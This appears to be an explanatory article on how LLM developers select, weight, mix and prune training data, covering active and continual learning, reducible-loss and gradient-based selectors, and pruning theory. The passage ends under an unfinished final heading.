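# Active and continual learning for curating the training data of large language models

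## What do active learning and continual learning mean for training data?

Active learning and continual learning are branches of machine learning concerned with the data a model learns from. In active learning, the model's current state determines which data it trains on next. In continual learning, a developer trains one model on several datasets in sequence and tries to preserve what the model learned from the earlier ones. Both ideas predate large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

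LLM developers have good reason to borrow from active and continual learning, because they have far more text than they can sensibly use. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) reports that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held about 250 billion pages at the time and was growing by three to five billion a month. Much of that text is repetitive or wrong, some of it may be hostile, and all of it ages. Dynamic curation means changing the contents or weights of the training data during or between training runs. Its advocates say it makes models cheaper to train and more resilient.

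### How a language model meets its data

An LLM handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it learns by predicting the next one. The loss is a number for how badly it predicted. For a text of T tokens it is

loss = −Σ log P(token t | all tokens before t), summed over t = 1 to T.

The correct token adds about 0.7 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the model gave it one in a hundred. The gradient gives the direction and steepness with which the loss would change if any one of the model's adjustable numbers (its parameters) increased slightly. Training nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. Fine-tuning is further training of a model on a smaller, more specialised dataset.

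Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. At this stage, the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and multilingual text. Continued pretraining uses the same next-token objective on different text. It can follow directly, as it did for this model, with 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully curated data. It can also come much later, when somebody adapts a released model to a new field or language. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, mainly covers this later case.

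Supervised fine-tuning trains an LLM on pairs of instructions and good responses, computing the loss only on the response. Reinforcement learning needs no example responses. The LLM attempts a task, a verifier or a human judge scores the result, and the update makes successful behaviour more likely. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the usual order as pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning. For their largest model, the K2-Horizon team instead trained five specialists by reinforcement learning, merged them, evaluated the merged model, and then fine-tuned it on demonstrations aimed at the gaps they had found. Choosing the last batch of data after evaluating the model is a rough, human-run version of active learning.

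Good data selection depends on the training stage. Albalak and colleagues note that in pretraining it mostly means discarding large quantities of poor text, whereas in fine-tuning it can mean finding extra samples that help with a particular task. Both stages start with a pool of candidate samples, and the model trains on a smaller or reweighted set drawn from it. For *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the pretraining pool held 9 trillion tokens and the training mix about 6 trillion.

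### From asking for labels to choosing text

Classical active learning dealt with a shortage of labels. In the standard setup described in *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009), the learning algorithm starts with a small labelled set and selects samples from a large unlabelled pool for an "oracle", usually a human annotator, to label. One simple selection rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the samples whose labels the model predicts with the least confidence.

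In *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, Lewis and Gale (1994) explained why labelling a random sample can be useless. If one news story in a thousand belongs to the category of interest, a random sample of 500 stories will usually contain no member of the category, and a classifier cannot learn from that. Lewis and Gale started instead with three known members. In each of 249 rounds, the classifier estimated the probability that each headline in a collection of some 319,000 belonged to the category. They then looked up the labels of four headlines with probabilities close to 50 per cent and retrained the classifier on everything labelled so far. In the best case, this cut the number of labels needed for a given level of performance 500-fold.

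Smaller gains are easier to find. Settles gives an example with two overlapping clouds of points. A classifier trained on 30 randomly chosen labels reaches 70 per cent accuracy, while one trained on 30 actively chosen labels reaches 90 per cent, because the actively chosen points lie near the boundary between the clouds. On the real task of sorting Usenet posts about baseball from posts about hockey, 30 random labels gave 73 per cent accuracy and 30 labels chosen by uncertainty sampling gave 81 per cent.

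Some LLM work still has this classical form. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes how Google fine-tuned models to recognise unsafe advertisements. An LLM first labelled a large set of ads. The team then looked for pairs of near-identical ads with opposite labels, sent them to human experts, fine-tuned on the experts' labels and repeated the process for five or six rounds. Fewer than 500 expert-labelled examples replaced about 100,000 crowdsourced ones. Agreement with the experts improved considerably for a model with 3.25 billion parameters but hardly changed for one with 1.8 billion. However, the experts' labels were also much better than the crowd's, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from choosing good examples and how much from labelling them well. Separating the two would require a random baseline,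 meaning a model trained on the same amount of data drawn at random from the same pool, with labels of the same quality.

Most LLM training data need no annotator, however, because the next token in ordinary text serves as the label. The scarce resource is computing power, so the decision shifts from which samples to label to which samples to train on. Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *From Selection to Generation*, add that an LLM can also write new samples, in which case the choice is not limited to the existing pool.

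Lewis and Gale observed that uncertainty sampling resembles training on the examples a classifier gets wrong, except that without labels one has to guess which those are. Text supplies its own labels, so anyone with a language model can compute its loss on a passage instead of guessing. But both a page of unfamiliar chemistry and a corrupted file can produce a high loss, and the scoring formulas that developers use are largely attempts to tell such cases apart.

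The selector is the rule or model that chooses which samples to train on. In the framework of Albalak and colleagues, it consists of a utility function, which gives each sample a utility score, and a selection mechanism, which turns that score into a decision. For example, the score might be the estimated probability that a page comes from Wikipedia, and the mechanism might keep every page that scores above 0.9. Using this selector is not active learning, because its scores don't depend on the model being trained. For LLMs, the term "active learning" is best reserved for methods in which the current model's state affects what it trains on next.

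### Learning new things and keeping old ones

Active learning chooses which data to use next, while continual learning concerns what happens to a model as new data keep arriving. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes the aim of continual learning as acquiring new knowledge while retaining the old. It identifies the persistent obstacle as catastrophic forgetting, a sharp drop in performance on earlier tasks after training on later ones.

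Training a language model on new data can make it forget what it learned earlier, because old and new abilities depend on the same parameters. A gradient computed on this month's legal contracts contains no direct information about last year's Python code, so an update that lowers the loss on contracts may raise it on code, and the training objective does not measure that increase. Developers can mix old data back in (replay) or penalise changes to parameters that seem important, but both methods interfere somewhat with learning the new material.

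Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem*, call this the stability–plasticity trade-off. A model with frozen parameters would forget nothing but could not learn, while one that adapted fully to every new batch would soon be good only at the latest material. They also argue that repeated updates gradually make a model worse at learning new material. If that is right, a developer cannot simply choose a fixed balance between old and new, because the trade-off gets worse as updates accumulate.

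The alternative to continual learning is to retrain from scratch on old and new data together. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) places retraining on the full corpus at the stable end of a spectrum and continual learning towards the adaptable end. Full retraining limits forgetting, but repeating a 15-trillion-token pretraining run every month is impractical.

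### The curation loop

The two methods are separable. A developer can select data actively for one training run and never touch the model again, or update a model every week on whatever arrives. Joined together, they form a loop:

1. The developer collects candidate samples into the pool.
2. The selector gives each sample a utility score. It may use the current model, a target set (a small trusted dataset that indicates what the model should be good at), or both.
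3. The selector keeps the high-scoring samples and drops the others, or keeps everything and gives weak samples less weight.
4. The model trains on the result for a set number of steps.
5. The developer evaluates the model on old abilities as well as new ones.
6. The selector scores the pool again, since a sample that was instructive earlier may now have little left to teach.
7. The developer adds new data to the pool, and the cycle returns to the scoring step.

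*DataFlex* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a training system for the inner part of this loop. The system can select samples, change the proportions of different sources, or reweight individual samples while a model trains. In one experiment, two models of roughly 3 and 7 billion parameters were fine-tuned on a pool of 100,000 instruction examples. Training ran normally for 100 steps as a warm-up, and then the system updated its selection of samples every 50 steps, 30 times in total. Some warm-up makes sense because an untrained model gives unreliable estimates of which samples are useful, a difficulty that Xia and colleagues call the cold start problem.

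The outer part of the loop, in which new data arrive and new versions go out, looks more like software maintenance. Jiang and colleagues propose that monitoring the deployed model should trigger each update, that tests should be comparable across versions, and that developers should be able to roll back a bad release. They examined more than 20 industrial LLMs and found that developers rarely combine these pieces into a reusable workflow, so the complete loop is still more a proposal than common practice.

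Evaluation can make such a loop look more successful than it is. If the test data resemble the target set, a working selector will raise the scores whether or not the model performs well on other data.

### Compared with filtering once

The usual alternative is a fixed filter. A developer cleans the pool, removes duplicates and runs a quality filter (a classifier that keeps documents resembling a chosen set of good text) before training. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Next-Generation LLM Training*, object that developers typically train on all the prepared data, often in random order, without considering what the model has already learned. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Data Curation in LLM Training*, call offline curation brittle because a change of model or task means running the entire pipeline again. They also argue that hard filtering reduces diversity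 and so harms generalisation. They prefer to keep every sample and adjust its weight during training.

These arguments come from people proposing a rival method, and the fixed filter has advantages. It needs one pass over the data, and the resulting dataset can be inspected by auditors and used to train several models. Rescoring during training requires repeated inference or per-sample gradients, and Liang and colleagues themselves say that many methods would need a prohibitive amount of compute to do this at the scale of trillions of tokens.

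In practice, much curation falls somewhere in between. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training on 10 trillion tokens, then filtering the same corpus at a much higher quality threshold and training on what remained for another trillion tokens. This is dynamic curation because the data changed between stages. But the developers could have planned the whole schedule before training began, and a stricter threshold does not by itself make the selector responsive to the model.

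### When the data change

A model generalises if it makes accurate predictions on data it has not seen. Generalising is easiest when the new data are similar to the training data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or select a model and the data the model later receives.

The difference may be in topic, as when a model trained mostly on news and encyclopaedias has to answer questions about hospital discharge notes. It may be in period, as when a model trained on text up to 2024 gets questions in 2026 about laws amended since then. Or it may be in user group. A tutoring model fine-tuned on university students' questions might struggle with questions from ten-year-olds, who spell differently and leave out context.

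Afdideh and colleagues distinguish covariate shift from concept drift. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer to any given input stays the same, as with the ten-year-old's question about fractions. In concept drift, the correct answer itself changes. For example, an ad that complied with last year's advertising rules may break this year's, even if the ad is the same. Better coverage in the original training data can help with covariate shift, but concept drift also requires someone to supply new information, because the old data now contain the wrong answer.

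Selection complicates this because it deliberately changes the distribution of the training data, making some kinds of text more common and others rarer or absent. Albalak and colleagues point out that a model generally performs well on new data from regions that its training data cover densely, so selecting text that resembles the intended use should improve performance there. Much of the case for active curation depends on whether this selection leaves the model weaker elsewhere.

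### Four meanings of resilience

"Resilience" covers at least four properties, and each needs its own test. Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, lists noise, deliberate poisoning, distribution mismatch, outdated text and forgetting among the data problems developers face. A method that fixes one of these problems may not help with the others.

Resistance to bad data means that errors, junk and poisoned samples (samples an attacker has planted to make the model misbehave) do little harm. Researchers can test it by adding known bad samples to the pool, then checking what the selector keeps and how the model behaves after training. They can measure retention of old abilities, the opposite of forgetting, by running the same tests before and after an update. To measure performance under distribution shift, they need test data from topics, periods or users that the target set did not represent,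 and they should compare the results with a random baseline. Up-to-date knowledge is the easiest to check, by asking the model about events that happened after the previous version's training data ended.

These properties can conflict. A model that retains last year's facts is wrong wherever the facts have changed. A filter strict enough to remove most junk may also remove dialect, slang and obscure subjects, which the model will need when its users change. Attackers can also use any channel that brings fresh data to a model. *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) considers defences that update a model on the inputs it receives after deployment, to adapt it to new kinds of attack. An attacker who knows about such a defence can send inputs designed to corrupt the updates and degrade the model's performance for everyone else.

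## How does a selector decide which samples are worth training on?

A selector ranks samples by a utility score, and each kind of score fails in a different way. Nearly all scores start from a quantity that training already produces, usually the model's loss or gradient on a sample, but they differ in what they compare it with.

Six invented samples show the differences. A developer fine-tuning a model can train on only two of them. The table gives each sample's loss under the current model and under a reference model, a second model usually trained on trusted data.

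| Sample | Current loss | Reference loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already learned | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| New and learnable | 2.5 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Near copy of the learnable text | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Garbled text | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.2 |
| Wrong answer | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| Rare dialect | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

A careful human editor would probably keep the learnable text and the dialect. The near copy adds little once the model has trained on the original, and the model would learn nothing useful from the garbled text or the wrong answer.

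Many of the methods below select samples at every training step, which is called online batch selection. The training software draws a large random batch of candidates from the pool, scores them, and updates the model on the best few.

### High loss and uncertainty

The simplest score is the current model's own loss,

utility(x) = L(x; θ),

where θ stands for the model's current parameters. Loshchilov and Hutter proposed selection of this kind in 2015. The reasoning is that a model has little left to learn from samples it already predicts well.

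Scoring a candidate takes one forward pass, in which the model makes predictions without computing a gradient. According to Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, a forward pass needs at most a third of the computation of a full training pass. Scoring ten candidates for every one used in training therefore takes up to about 3.3 times as much computation as the training itself. Extra machines can do the scoring in parallel, which saves time but not computation. In *No Train No Gain* (2023), pretraining the small language model BERT with a milder version of high-loss selection took about 1.7 times as long as ordinary training.

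On the six samples, the high-loss rule picks the garbled text and the wrong answer, the two worst choices. It also favours bad samples in real data. In *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) replaced 20 per cent of the responses in a fine-tuning set with responses to other prompts. Of the samples the high-loss rule then selected, 43.6 per cent were corrupted, more than twice the share expected from random selection. Selecting samples with large gradients has the same weakness. When Mindermann and colleagues randomly switched 10 per cent of the labels in a dataset, both rules chose far more mislabelled samples than random sampling would have.

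Uncertainty sampling needs no labels, and it commonly scores a sample by the entropy of the model's prediction, −Σ p log p summed over the possible answers, which is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly. But some text stays hard to predict however much text a model has trained on. Thousands of names could follow "The winner of the raffle was", and training on one of them doesn't help the model predict the winner of the next raffle.

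Curriculum learning avoids the junk by starting with easy samples. But it can't skip text the model has already learned, so of the six samples, it would start with the one whose loss is 0.2.

### Reducible loss

Mindermann and colleagues dealt with both problems by subtracting the loss of a reference model:

utility(x) = L(x; θ) − L(x; θ_ref).

Reducible holdout loss selection (RHO-LOSS) compares a sample's loss under the current model with its loss under a reference model. Text that the current model has already learned scores low because its current loss is low. Garbled text scores low because both models predict it badly. A sample scores high when the current model predicts it badly and the reference model predicts it well, which is decent evidence that the sample is learnable.

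The formula comes from a slightly different question: which sample, once the model had trained on it, would most improve its predictions on held-out data? Trying every candidate would be absurdly expensive, but Bayes' rule offers a way round. If D is the data seen so far and H the held-out set, then

log P(H | D, x) − log P(H | D) = log P(x | D, H) − log P(x | D).

In words, x helps predict the held-out data H exactly as much as H helps predict x. The right-hand side is the loss on x of a model trained on D, minus the loss on x of a model trained on both D and H.

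Even that would require updating a second model along with the first, so Mindermann and colleagues trained a small reference model once, on the held-out data alone. These shortcuts change the ranking considerably. In a test on images of handwritten digits, they compared the resulting scores with scores from a close approximation to the exact formula, which needs far more computation. The rank correlation was 0.63 with a reference model that was never updated, and 0.51 when they also cut its parameters to a quarter. The simplified method still avoided mislabelled samples, perhaps because a weak model predicts random labels as badly as a strong model does.

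The reference model needs to score each sample only once, and several training runs can share its scores. Most of the compute goes to the current model, which has to rescore candidates throughout training. *Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining* (2023), an early adaptation of the method, gives the total computation over T steps as on the order of T × [C₁(B + b) + C₂B], where B is the number of candidates, b is the number selected, and C₁ and C₂ are the compute needed for a forward pass through the main and reference models. In the *No Train No Gain* experiments, RHO-LOSS with ten candidates for each sample selected took about 5.3 times as long as ordinary pretraining.

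Selecting by reducible loss picks the learnable text (1.9) and its near copy (1.8) from the six samples. This avoids the junk but uses half the selection budget on a repeat, because each sample is scored independently of the others. Repeats are common in real pools. Wu cites estimates that between 3 and 14 per cent of tokens in web datasets appear in near-identical form in several documents.

Later methods keep the subtraction used in RHO-LOSS but change other parts of the method. JEST (2024), designed for models that learn from images and text, scores samples jointly instead of one by one. According to Chen and colleagues, BLADE (2026) keeps the reference model synchronised with the model being trained, which removes one of the shortcuts in RHO-LOSS.

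### Gradient alignment with a target set

A developer without a reference model may still have a target set, sometimes of only a handful of examples. Gradient alignment estimates how much one training step on a sample would lower the loss on that set.

The estimate takes two lines of algebra. Let g(x) be the gradient of the loss on a candidate x, g(z) the gradient on a target example z, and η the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. A step of plain gradient descent on x moves the parameters to

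θ′ = θ − η g(x).

If the step is small, the loss on z changes by roughly its slope times the distance moved (a first-order Taylor expansion):

L(z; θ′) ≈ L(z; θ) + g(z) · (θ′ − θ) = L(z; θ) − η g(x) · g(z).

One step on x therefore lowers the target loss by about the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients.

Suppose a model has two parameters, the learning rate is 0.01 and the target gradient is (2, 1). A sample with gradient (1, 1) has a dot product of 3 with the target gradient, so training on it should lower the target loss by about 0.03. A sample with gradient (−1, 1) has a dot product of −1 and should raise the loss by 0.01. A rule that selects large gradients would rank a sample with gradient (−3, 6) highest, but its dot product is zero, so training on it should not change the target loss.

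Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, turned this estimate into a way of choosing instruction data. Applying the formula directly did not work well, for several reasons:

- LLM developers rarely use plain gradient descent. The Adam optimiser rescales each parameter's step according to its past gradients, so LESS replaces g(x) with the step that Adam would take.
- A response's gradient is an average over its tokens, and short responses tend to have larger ones. The raw dot product therefore favours short responses. LESS uses cosine similarity instead, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths.
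- The gradient of a model with seven billion parameters has seven billion entries. LESS computes gradients only for a small set of add-on parameters (a technique called LoRA), then compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers by random projection, which roughly preserves dot products.
- The gradients depend on the state of the model, which depends on the data not yet chosen. To break the circle, LESS first trains a model on a random 5 per cent of the pool, saves it at four points, and adds up the similarities from all four.

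The highest-scoring 5 per cent of the pool then becomes the training set. Computing the gradient features for about 270,000 examples took 48 hours on a single A100 graphics processor, but the developer can reuse the stored features for another target set. Selection took under a minute. LESS is not strictly active learning, because it selects once, before the main training run.

One case suggests that gradients capture more than shared vocabulary. When the target was a Bengali question-answering example, a selector based on word frequencies and one based on the model's internal representations both chose Bengali samples from unrelated tasks, one of which was hate speech detection. LESS, which uses gradients, chose an English sample that, like the target, required answering a question from a passage.

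Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, 2026) tested this more systematically. They sorted a pool into ten bands by distance from the target set and trained a separate model on 500 samples from each band. When they measured distance with LESS gradients, training on samples from farther away reliably produced a higher loss on the target set. Distances based on two kinds of text representation predicted the loss poorly. But a lower loss did not always bring better answers. In the nearest band, an ordinary sentence encoder beat LESS on four of the five tasks despite a much higher loss.

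They also found that the rule for turning scores into a selection matters. The original LESS rule, which takes the samples with the highest scores overall, often did worse than going through the target examples in turn and taking the nearest sample to each. Under the LESS rule, the close matches of a few target examples can fill the whole budget. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that LESS also gives two identical samples the same score, as though training on both would help twice as much as training on one.

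Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *GREATS*, tackled duplication and stale scores together. GREATS scores candidates at every training step and builds each batch one sample at a time. If S is the set of samples already chosen for the batch, the estimated gain from adding x is

gain(x | S) ≈ η g(x) · g(z) − η² g(x) · H Σ g(s), summed over s in S.

The matrix H, called the Hessian, describes how the target gradient changes as the parameters move. The first term is the alignment score, and the second is a penalty for resembling samples already in the batch. Computing H for an LLM is impractical, so GREATS replaces it with the identity matrix, which reduces the penalty to a dot product between training gradients. This may understate the overlap, because the penalty has an extra factor of η, which is usually tiny, and without the true curvature little may offset it.

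GREATS is fast because it uses a technique called the ghost inner product. In a typical layer of a neural network, one token's gradient is the product of two much smaller vectors, the layer's input a and the error signal b at its output. The dot product of two such gradients is (a · a′)(b · b′). In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this means working with 8,192 numbers per gradient instead of almost 17 million. In a test on a small GPT model, ordinary training processed 76.2 samples a second and GREATS processed 71.3. Computing every gradient separately reduced the speed to 4.2 samples a second.

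The original GREATS calculation assumes plain gradient descent, but most later work accounts for the optimiser. *OPUS* (2026) applies optimiser-aware scoring to pretraining and compresses the gradients further. Wang, Baghershahi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Filter-then-Weight* that under Adam the effect of a batch is not the sum of the effects of its samples. Their method finds the sample whose gradient best matches the target gradient, subtracts that sample's gradient from the target, and repeats with the remainder until it has a full set. It then calculates a weight for each sample.

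Other recent methods need no target set. LOOM, the method of Chen and colleagues, compares each candidate's gradient with the average gradient of the other candidates in the batch. Excluding the candidate itself is essential because, in a batch of B samples, including sample j would add g(j) · g(j)/B to its score, a term that is always positive and tends to be largest for the noisiest samples. In the test with 20 per cent corrupted responses, corrupted samples made up 27.5 per cent of those selected by an older method that included this term, 9.8 per cent of those selected by GREATS, which had a few clean target examples to work with, and 3.6 per cent of those selected by LOOM. LOOM added about 5 per cent to training time. Its main weakness is that near copies in a batch raise one another's scores.

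*PRISM* (2026) also works without a target set. Heavy-tailed noise and the optimiser's behaviour distort dot products between raw gradients, so PRISM rescales the gradients before comparing them. The next step is meant to separate directions that many samples share from the effect of a few unusually large gradients.

### Learned predictors of influence

Gradient alignment requires a backward pass for every candidate, so it is hard to run on a pool of trillions of tokens. MATES (Yu, Das and Xiong, 2024) measures the influence of a small number of documents and trains another model to predict the influence of the rest.

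For each document in a sample of the pool, the current model takes one trial training step, and the software records how much the loss on a target set falls:

u(x) = L(target; θ) − L(target; θ after one step on x).

This directly measures the quantity that the dot product approximates. A small language model then learns to predict u(x) from the text of x and scores the remaining documents. MATES repeats the measurements and updates the predictor as pretraining goes on.

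Most of the compute goes to the trial steps and to running the small model on every document it scores. The main risk is that the predictor learns a shortcut. If most of the helpful documents in the sample happen to be tidy explanatory prose, it may give low scores to a valuable forum thread that doesn't look like the others. Its scores also become outdated between updates, because the model being trained keeps changing.

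MATES treats each document separately, so it overrates repeats, as reducible loss does. Group-MATES, its 2025 successor, measures the effect of training on groups of documents and learns how a document's influence depends on the others in its group. This is closer to what happens in training, but influence is harder to predict because there are far more possible groups than documents.

### Diversity and coverage

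Some methods put coverage of the pool first. The core-set method that Sener and Savarese published in 2018 represents each sample as a point in space and chooses a set S that makes

max over x in the pool of [min over s in S of distance(x, s)]

as small as possible. No sample should be far from its nearest chosen neighbour. A simple approximation keeps adding whichever sample is farthest from everything chosen so far. This needs one representation per sample and a great many distance calculations, but no gradients. Unfortunately, garbled text is far from everything, so a pure coverage rule tends to seek it out.

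BADGE, from 2020, combines diversity with uncertainty. For each unlabelled sample, it computes the gradient in the model's last layer, treating the model's most likely answer as correct. The gradient is longer when the model is less certain, and samples that would change the model in different ways have gradients pointing in different directions. BADGE then picks samples at random, favouring those whose gradients lie far from the ones already chosen. It was designed for classifiers with a modest number of categories. For an LLM with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and an internal width of 4,096, the last-layer gradient has about 400 million entries. BADGE can also still favour a sample merely because it confuses the model.

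*Utility-Diversity Aware Online Batch Selection for LLM Supervised Fine-tuning* (2025) adapts this approach to LLMs with UDS, a method that needs less computation. UDS uses the model's logits, the raw scores it gives to every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. The logits for a passage form a matrix with one row per token. UDS computes the sum of the matrix's singular values (its nuclear norm), which is large when the scores are large and the rows differ from one another. It then adds a measure of the sample's distance from recent samples, which it stores in compressed form in a small memory buffer. The buffer lets UDS penalise samples that repeat material from earlier batches, while GREATS penalises repetition only within the current batch.

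UDS computes gradients only for the samples it selects. In tests by Chen and colleagues, it kept half of each batch and ran 1.21 times as fast as training on whole batches. But it has no trusted data to compare samples with, and it filters out corrupted samples much less effectively than GREATS or LOOM. When 20 per cent of responses were corrupted, 15.2 per cent of the samples it selected were corrupted.

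Diversity works better as a correction to another score than as a score in its own right. One simple combination is

score(x | S) = reducible loss of x − λ × (highest similarity between x and any sample in S),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Take λ = 1, and suppose that the near copy has a similarity of 0.95 to the learnable text and the dialect a similarity of 0.1. The learnable text goes in first, with 1.9. The copy's score then falls from 1.8 to 0.85 and the dialect's from 1.3 to 1.2, so the dialect takes the second place. The selector has now made the same choice as the human editor.

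### Blind spots

That result depended on the reference model predicting the dialect fairly well. Suppose that its trusted training data contained almost none of the dialect, and that its loss on the dialect sample is 2.9 instead of 1.7. The sample's reducible loss drops from 1.3 to 0.1, and the near copy takes its place, even though the sample and the current model are unchanged. The score is the same whether the text is unpredictable or the reference model never learned the dialect, so the selector can pass over useful text that its reference model predicts poorly.

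Mindermann and colleagues saw a mild form of this in images. They built a dataset in which 80 per cent of the pictures came from 20 per cent of the categories, and RHO-LOSS selected somewhat fewer pictures from the rare categories than random sampling would. This was correct for their purposes because the test data had the same skew. They also observed that the method could favour minority groups or disadvantage them. A model learns common material quickly, which leaves more reducible loss in the rare material, but training on rare material also lowers the loss on held-out data less. They suggested training the reference model on balanced data.

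Gradient methods have a similar problem. If no target example resembles the dialect, training on dialect text may not measurably reduce the target loss. LOOM replaces the target set with the rest of the batch, so the majority of the batch determines which samples are favoured. Chen and colleagues warn that this could down-weight minority dialects and uncommon viewpoints. When they pooled four training sets, LOOM gave too little weight to the smallest, a set of mathematics problems that made up 5 per cent of the total. They fixed this by computing a separate target for each source.

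Selecting samples by high loss has its faults, but it doesn't use a reference model, so a bad one can't cause it to drop a dialect. Any score that uses trusted data to recognise junk is also likely to mistake some unfamiliar text for junk, and how often depends on what the trusted data cover.

### Choosing between whole sources

Developers also make a coarser choice, about how much to take from each source. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, describe a mixture as a vector of weights

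w = (w₁, …, wₙ), with every wᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ wᵢ = 1,

where wᵢ is the probability that the next training sample comes from source i. The goal is to find the weights that give the lowest loss on held-out data after training. Testing each candidate mixture properly would mean pretraining a model on it, so in practice every method is an approximation.

The approximations that need the least computation are simple rules. Multilingual developers often raise each source's share of the text to the power 1/T, then rescale the shares to add up to one. With T = 3.33, a value used for several well-known models, a language that makes up 10 per cent of the text gets about 34 per cent of the training if a single other language makes up the rest. This takes almost no computation, but it can mean repeating a small source many times.

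RegMix, an influential method from before 2025, trains hundreds of tiny models on different data mixtures, fits a regression that predicts the final loss from the mixture weights, and searches for the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. The large model then trains on that mixture from start to finish.

Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *REGMIX-D*, noticed that this throws away most of what the tiny models reveal, because each one produces a whole curve of losses and RegMix uses only the last point. Their regression learns steps along the curve:

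(training step, mixture, current loss) → loss at the next checkpoint.

At each of five points in training, the software tries many mixtures in this formula and switches to a blend of the best. The offline version plans the whole schedule in advance and feeds each predicted loss into the next prediction, so errors can build up. The online version uses the large model's real loss at each switch. It first multiplies that loss by about 1.4 to convert it to the small models' scale, because the large model has a billion parameters and the small ones have a million.

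Averaged over 13 tasks, the online version scored 48.4 per cent, the offline version 48.1, the fixed RegMix mixture 47.4 and a hand-chosen mixture 44.8. Most of the improvement over the hand-chosen mixture therefore came from choosing good weights at the start. Zhao and colleagues also optimised the schedule for loss on a single source, ordinary web pages, so it too has a narrow target set.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *TiKMiX*, measure the influence of each source on the large model itself. For a source G and a validation loss f, their score is

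I(G) = −∇f · H⁻¹ Σ g(x), summed over x in G,

where ∇f is the gradient of f and H here describes the curvature of the training loss. This is the gradient dot product again, corrected for curvature and applied to a whole source at once. The software adds up the gradients of a source before it does the expensive calculation with H⁻¹, so that calculation happens once per source and not once per document.

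Between stages of training, TiKMiX uses these influences to choose new weights. It looks for a mixture with a large total benefit, similar benefits across the validation tasks, and weights that are not too concentrated on a few sources. The estimated benefit to every task must also be at least as large as under the previous mixture. This version, TiKMiX-D, assumes that the effects of different sources simply add up. TiKMiX-M drops that assumption by estimating the influence of many nearby mixtures and fitting a regression to the results. The paper tests the approach on training runs of up to a trillion tokens and reports that the sources most useful to a model changed as training progressed, and did so differently in models of different sizes.

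Source weights are too coarse to remove a garbled page from a good website, so developers often combine them with sample-level selection. But they can help with the dialect in the six-sample example, because a developer who treats dialect text as a source can guarantee it a share of the training, however the reference model scores it. Someone first has to notice the dialect and label it.

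## When can training on fewer samples give a better model?

Pruning means dropping part of a dataset before training starts. A pruned dataset may beat a random sample of the same size, which is useful to a developer who cannot train on the full dataset. It may also beat the full dataset, but this is harder to achieve because an ideal learner could ignore any samples it did not need. The theory covers both cases, but nearly all of it assumes that the test data come from the same distribution as the full dataset.

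### Hard samples or easy ones

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, analysed pruning in a setting simple enough to solve with mathematics. Each input x is a list of N random numbers drawn from a bell curve. A "teacher", which is a fixed list T of N numbers, gives each input a label:

y = sign(T · x).

The teacher divides the space of inputs with a flat boundary, labelling one side +1 and the other −1. A "student", a linear classifier called a perceptron, learns that boundary from P labelled samples. Samples close to the boundary are hard to classify because a small error in the student's boundary puts them on the wrong side, while samples far from it are easy.

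The pruning method first trains a probe student J briefly and computes each sample's margin, J · (yx). It then keeps the fraction f of samples with the smallest margins and trains a new student on those alone.

Which samples to keep depends on P/N, the number of samples per parameter. Keeping the hard samples works much better than keeping the same number at random when this ratio is large, but worse than random when it is small. In that case, it is better to keep the easy samples.

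A crude way of learning T, adding up the vectors yx for all the samples, shows why. Each sample contributes its margin in the direction of T, plus random noise in every other direction. The noise is about the same size for hard and easy samples, so when there are few samples, the ones with large margins give a better estimate of T's direction. Once the student has roughly located the boundary, it would classify another easy sample correctly without training on it, and only samples near the boundary can correct it further.

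With random sampling, the student's error falls in proportion to 1/P, where P is the number of training samples, so halving the error takes twice the data. Sorscher and colleagues showed that pruning can make the error fall exponentially with the number of samples kept, but only if the developer prunes a larger share as the pool grows. If the developer keeps a fixed fraction, the error falls quickly at first and then returns to the slower 1/P rate.

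They found the same switch from easy to hard samples when they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. On ImageNet, which is much larger, only a few of the scores they tested let them remove even 20 per cent of the images without lowering accuracy. They could prune far more data when fine-tuning pretrained models. A pretrained model fine-tuned on a tenth of CIFAR-10 did at least as well as one fine-tuned on all of it, perhaps because it had already learned during pretraining what it would have learned from the easy samples.

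The perceptron analysis assumes that every label is correct. If some are wrong, keeping the samples with the smallest margins tends to keep the mislabelled ones, as selecting by high loss does, because their margins are negative under an accurate probe. The random inputs also contain no rare topics or dialects. ImageNet does have categories, and in the experiments on it, every pruning score made the imbalance between them worse, so Sorscher and colleagues had to partly rebalance them by hand.

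### What an imperfect selector costs

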